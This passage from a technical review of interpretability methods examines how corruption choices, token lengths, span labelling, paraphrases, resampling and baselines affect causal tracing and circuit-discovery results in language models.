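Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the recipient's name gave it 58% of their attention. When a replacement swapped the roles of the two names, their attention shifted accordingly. Noise instead split their attention between the names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. They don't conclude that the layer 16 peak is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

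They recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise only when the tokens can't be aligned or no similar name exists. They also prefer measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers to measuring the right answer's probability. This choice directly affects the claim about the last subject token. The table shows the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the middle tokens of the name.

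| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle of the name had a larger total effect than its last token. Two papers using the same prompts could therefore report different decisive tokens if they used different measures.

Requiring the clean and corrupted prompts to have the same number of tokens prevents a shift in position between them, but tokens at the same position can still have different roles. The last token of "Eiffel Tower" is a whole word, while the last token of "Colosseum" may be a fragment. The requirement also excludes many comparisons between surface forms, such as "PlayStation" and "PLAYSTATION", which differ in token count.

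### Aligning spans of different lengths

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a method that can compare names of different lengths by dividing each prompt into labelled spans. For example, they might label "war" as the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and would give "Black Plague" the same label in another prompt.

The method first scores every connection between actual tokens. It then adds up the scores of all connections that run between the same two spans, and averages these totals over the prompts:

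$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $e$ is a connection between two spans, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to $e$. Each of these connections $e'$ has a score $g_x(e')$. After choosing a circuit of spans, the method converts it back into tokens to test it on each prompt.

Most automatic searches instead add up a connection's scores over the whole prompt, so a positive score at one position can cancel a negative score at another. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Haklay and colleagues found that preventing this cancellation changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, whereas rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 4%. Circuits that distinguished positions also reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections.

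The result depends on the labels, which Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply. Claude grouped all four digits of a starting year into one span, whereas the human labels separated the first two digits from the last two. When they told Claude which tokens most influenced the model being studied, it made the same split as the human labels, and its labels generally led to circuits about as faithful as those from human labels.

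All prompts must contain the spans in the same order. "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" could share one set of labels. "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" would need a different set because it puts "downtown" before the name. The method can therefore align names of different lengths, but not every rewording of a sentence.

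Summing scores within a span also hides which part of a name matters. The sum would not distinguish "Windows Media Player", where the first word was decisive in Meng and colleagues' trace, from "NTFS", where the last letter was. Positive and negative scores within a long name can still cancel out.

Labels can't fix every mismatch between tokenizers. Haklay and colleagues didn't test Llama 3 8B on the Greater-than task because the model's tokenizer doesn't suit it. The problem is presumably that the tokenizer doesn't split years into two pairs of digits. Méloux and colleagues ran a Greater-than task on Llama 3.2 1B. If that model's tokenizer splits years the same way as Llama 3 8B's, its circuits and GPT-2's may describe different computations even though the task has the same name.

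### Averaging over the text before a name

ROME's averaged key covers only one form of a name, but a researcher could include other forms in the average. Suppose that after whitening, the keys $a$ for "PlayStation" and $b$ for "PLAYSTATION" both have length 1 and are at right angles. An edit computed from $a$ would have no effect on $b$. For the average key $k_* = (a+b)/2$, the formula for the share of an edit that each form receives gives

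$$s(a) = s(b) = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1,$$

so both forms receive the full edit. The cost is more spillover. An unrelated subject with a similarity of 0.2 to each form would receive 40% of the change, up from 20% for an edit computed from one form. This calculation covers only the edited layer, and later layers might still treat the two forms differently.

### Held-out wording

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) test new wording unusually carefully in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They looked for attention heads that help Pythia 410M decide which of two states has more support. Each prompt contains 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and a question about whether more of them support one state than the other. Each state word appears eight times and eight reports are negative, whatever the right answer, so the model can't succeed by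 counting words. This prevents hints like the one "downtown" gives about Seattle.

They selected eight heads using one bank of sentences, then tested those heads on separately written paraphrases about states that had not appeared during selection. The unaltered model was right on 77.2% of these paraphrases.

| Heads removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight selected on the first bank of sentences | 15.2 points |
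| Eight selected on sequences of repeated symbols | 8.2 points |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The selected heads evidently matter for sentences beyond those used to find them. However, the test changed wording and subject matter together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing.

Li and colleagues also kept the heads fixed, and they point out that a new search on other prompts would test a different claim. Chen and colleagues repeated their search for each phrasing of a fact, and for many facts they found few neurons in common across phrasings. The two results are compatible, because a site found with one phrasing can work for another even if a new search would choose a different site. Steering a model mainly requires the fixed site to keep working, while showing that the model computes something *only* at that site requires the repeated search as well.

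Tests that reword only the question can also miss a dependence on the answer words. On the symbol sequences, Li and colleagues selected heads using the model's preference between "various" and "successful". Removing the same heads eliminated 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". A new search using "cat" and "dog" found heads that accounted for 64% of the effect, and their overlap with the original heads was just 0.24.

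### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between the circuits found on different resamples exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share at least 89 to meet that threshold. A circuit with a single connection can meet it easily, so researchers also need to report the circuit's size and how well it reproduces the model's behaviour.

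Resampling measures how much a result depends on which prompts happened to be in the dataset, but it can't add new wordings. If every prompt uses one template, the circuits found across resamples may agree almost perfectly even if the model uses a different circuit for another template.

Each relation in CounterFact has its own prompt templates, so prompts about the same relation are not fully independent. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging the results within each relation and resampling whole relations, in addition to resampling individual facts. This did not change their main conclusions. Researchers who study phrasing could resample whole templates in the same way, but they would need more than a handful of templates.

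Repeating an experiment on identical prompts doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts. For this reason, Li and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for results on some fixed symbol sequences that they ran several times.

### Random sites

A comparison with random sites tests whether the chosen site is special, and it changed Lu and colleagues' conclusion about Mixtral. Restoring the output of one selected expert raised the true answer's lead by 0.10 logits, but restoring a randomly chosen active expert in the same layer raised it by 0.18 logits more. The two experts that the router had chosen did outperform other pairs, so the effect on fact recall came from the pair and not from the selected expert.

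In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 restored 0.46 logits, about half of the whole layer's effect and 0.40 more than random active experts. Some of this advantage came from the size of the change. The expert restored 0.46 logits more than the one with the most similar router weight, but 0.19 more when Lu and colleagues scaled both changes to the same size. Inserting the expert's activation from a different fact restored nothing.

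A fair comparison also needs edits at the random sites to be optimised as well as those at the proposed site, as Wang and Veitch showed with truthfulness. The corresponding control for a token split is a random split that adds the same number of tokens, which Wolf and colleagues used in their refusal experiments. Neither control tests whether a site would still differ from random sites under another phrasing, unless the experimenter repeats the comparison for each phrasing.

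### Matching on confidence

Lu and colleagues' minimum lead of 1 logit means the true answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the false one. But the filter has no upper limit, so the average can still mix answers that barely passed with answers the model gave a probability near 1.

Zhang and Nanda divide each change in the logit difference by the total change between the corrupted and clean runs, so a full recovery always scores 1. This adjusts for how much the corruption changed the logit difference, but the score becomes unreliable when the total change is close to zero, as Wu and colleagues found for faithfulness.

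Park and Jo group facts by the answer's probability, which controls for confidence more directly. To test phrasing, researchers could trace each fact in two wordings and compare only pairs in which the answer has a similar probability. This would also remove facts for which one wording contains a strong hint.

### What to compare an overlap with

Suppose the circuits from two wordings have 100 connections each and share 50, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. Whether this is low depends on what it is compared with. Two random sets of 100 from GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections would share about 0.3 connections on average ($100^2/32{,}491$).

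| Illustrative comparison | Connections shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings | 50 | 0.33 |
| Two random sets | about 0.3 | about 0.002 |
| Two resamples of one wording, unstable search | 55 | 0.38 |
| Two resamples of one wording, stable search | 90 | 0.82 |

The overlap of 0.33 between wordings is far above chance, so the circuits clearly have something in common. Readers can't tell from this figure alone how much the wording matters, because that depends on how much the circuits from resamples of one wording overlap. If they overlap by only 0.38, changing the wording made little difference beyond the instability of the search. If they overlap by 0.82, the wording matters a great deal.

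Random sets are also too easy a baseline, because some components take part in almost every task. If circuits for two unrelated tasks also shared 50 connections, the overlap between the two wordings would not be evidence of a task-specific mechanism. Wu and colleagues compared circuits across different tasks as well as across different templates.

### Splitting an average by name length

Averages over names of different lengths can be just as hard to interpret. Each number in this made-up example is how much of the right answer's probability a trace restores at the last subject token, in percentage points.

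| Layer | Two-token names | Four-token names | Average, half of each | Average, 80% two-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

With equal numbers of short and long names, the average peaks at layer 12, where neither group peaks. Adding more short names moves this peak to layer 8, even though each group's trace stays the same. Bootstrap resampling would not reveal the problem, because each resample would contain roughly the same mix of short and long names.

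Splitting the results by token count would reveal the two groups, but it wouldn't show that token count caused the difference. Long names may be rarer or belong to different kinds of things. A researcher could narrow down the cause by comparing short and long names within one relation and at similar levels of confidence.

### Which checks papers combine

The table lists the checks that six papers describe in their text, with a dash where the main text describes none.

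| Paper | Token length or position | New wording or content | Resampling | Comparison for the site or circuit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | Replacements of equal length | — | — | — | Scores scaled by total effect |
| Haklay and colleagues | Labelled spans | — | Three subsets of the data | — | Correct answers only, in two of three tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | Single-token answers | Relations left out of the selection | Bootstrap over facts and relations | Random active experts | Minimum lead |
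| Li and colleagues | Single-token answers | Held-out paraphrases | Bootstrap for some results | Random heads in the same layers | — |
| Méloux and colleagues | — | Paraphrases in two of three tasks | 100 bootstrap resamples | — | — |
| Wu and colleagues | — | Circuits compared across templates | Four samples per task | Circuits for other tasks | — |

These papers are probably more careful than most, since several set out to study the reliability of such methods. Wu and colleagues note that some earlier studies tested paraphrases, but that this is not yet standard practice. They suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention on the model.

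Software may make some checks routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, grades a dataset green, yellow or red before the search for a circuit begins. A red grade could keep a researcher from running the search on unsuitable data. But the toolkit grades the dataset before there is a circuit to test, so even a green grade can't show that the circuit will work with another phrasing.

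None of the six main texts reports results separately by the number of tokens in a name. Researchers who tested names of different lengths and saved the result for each prompt could add this breakdown without rerunning the model.
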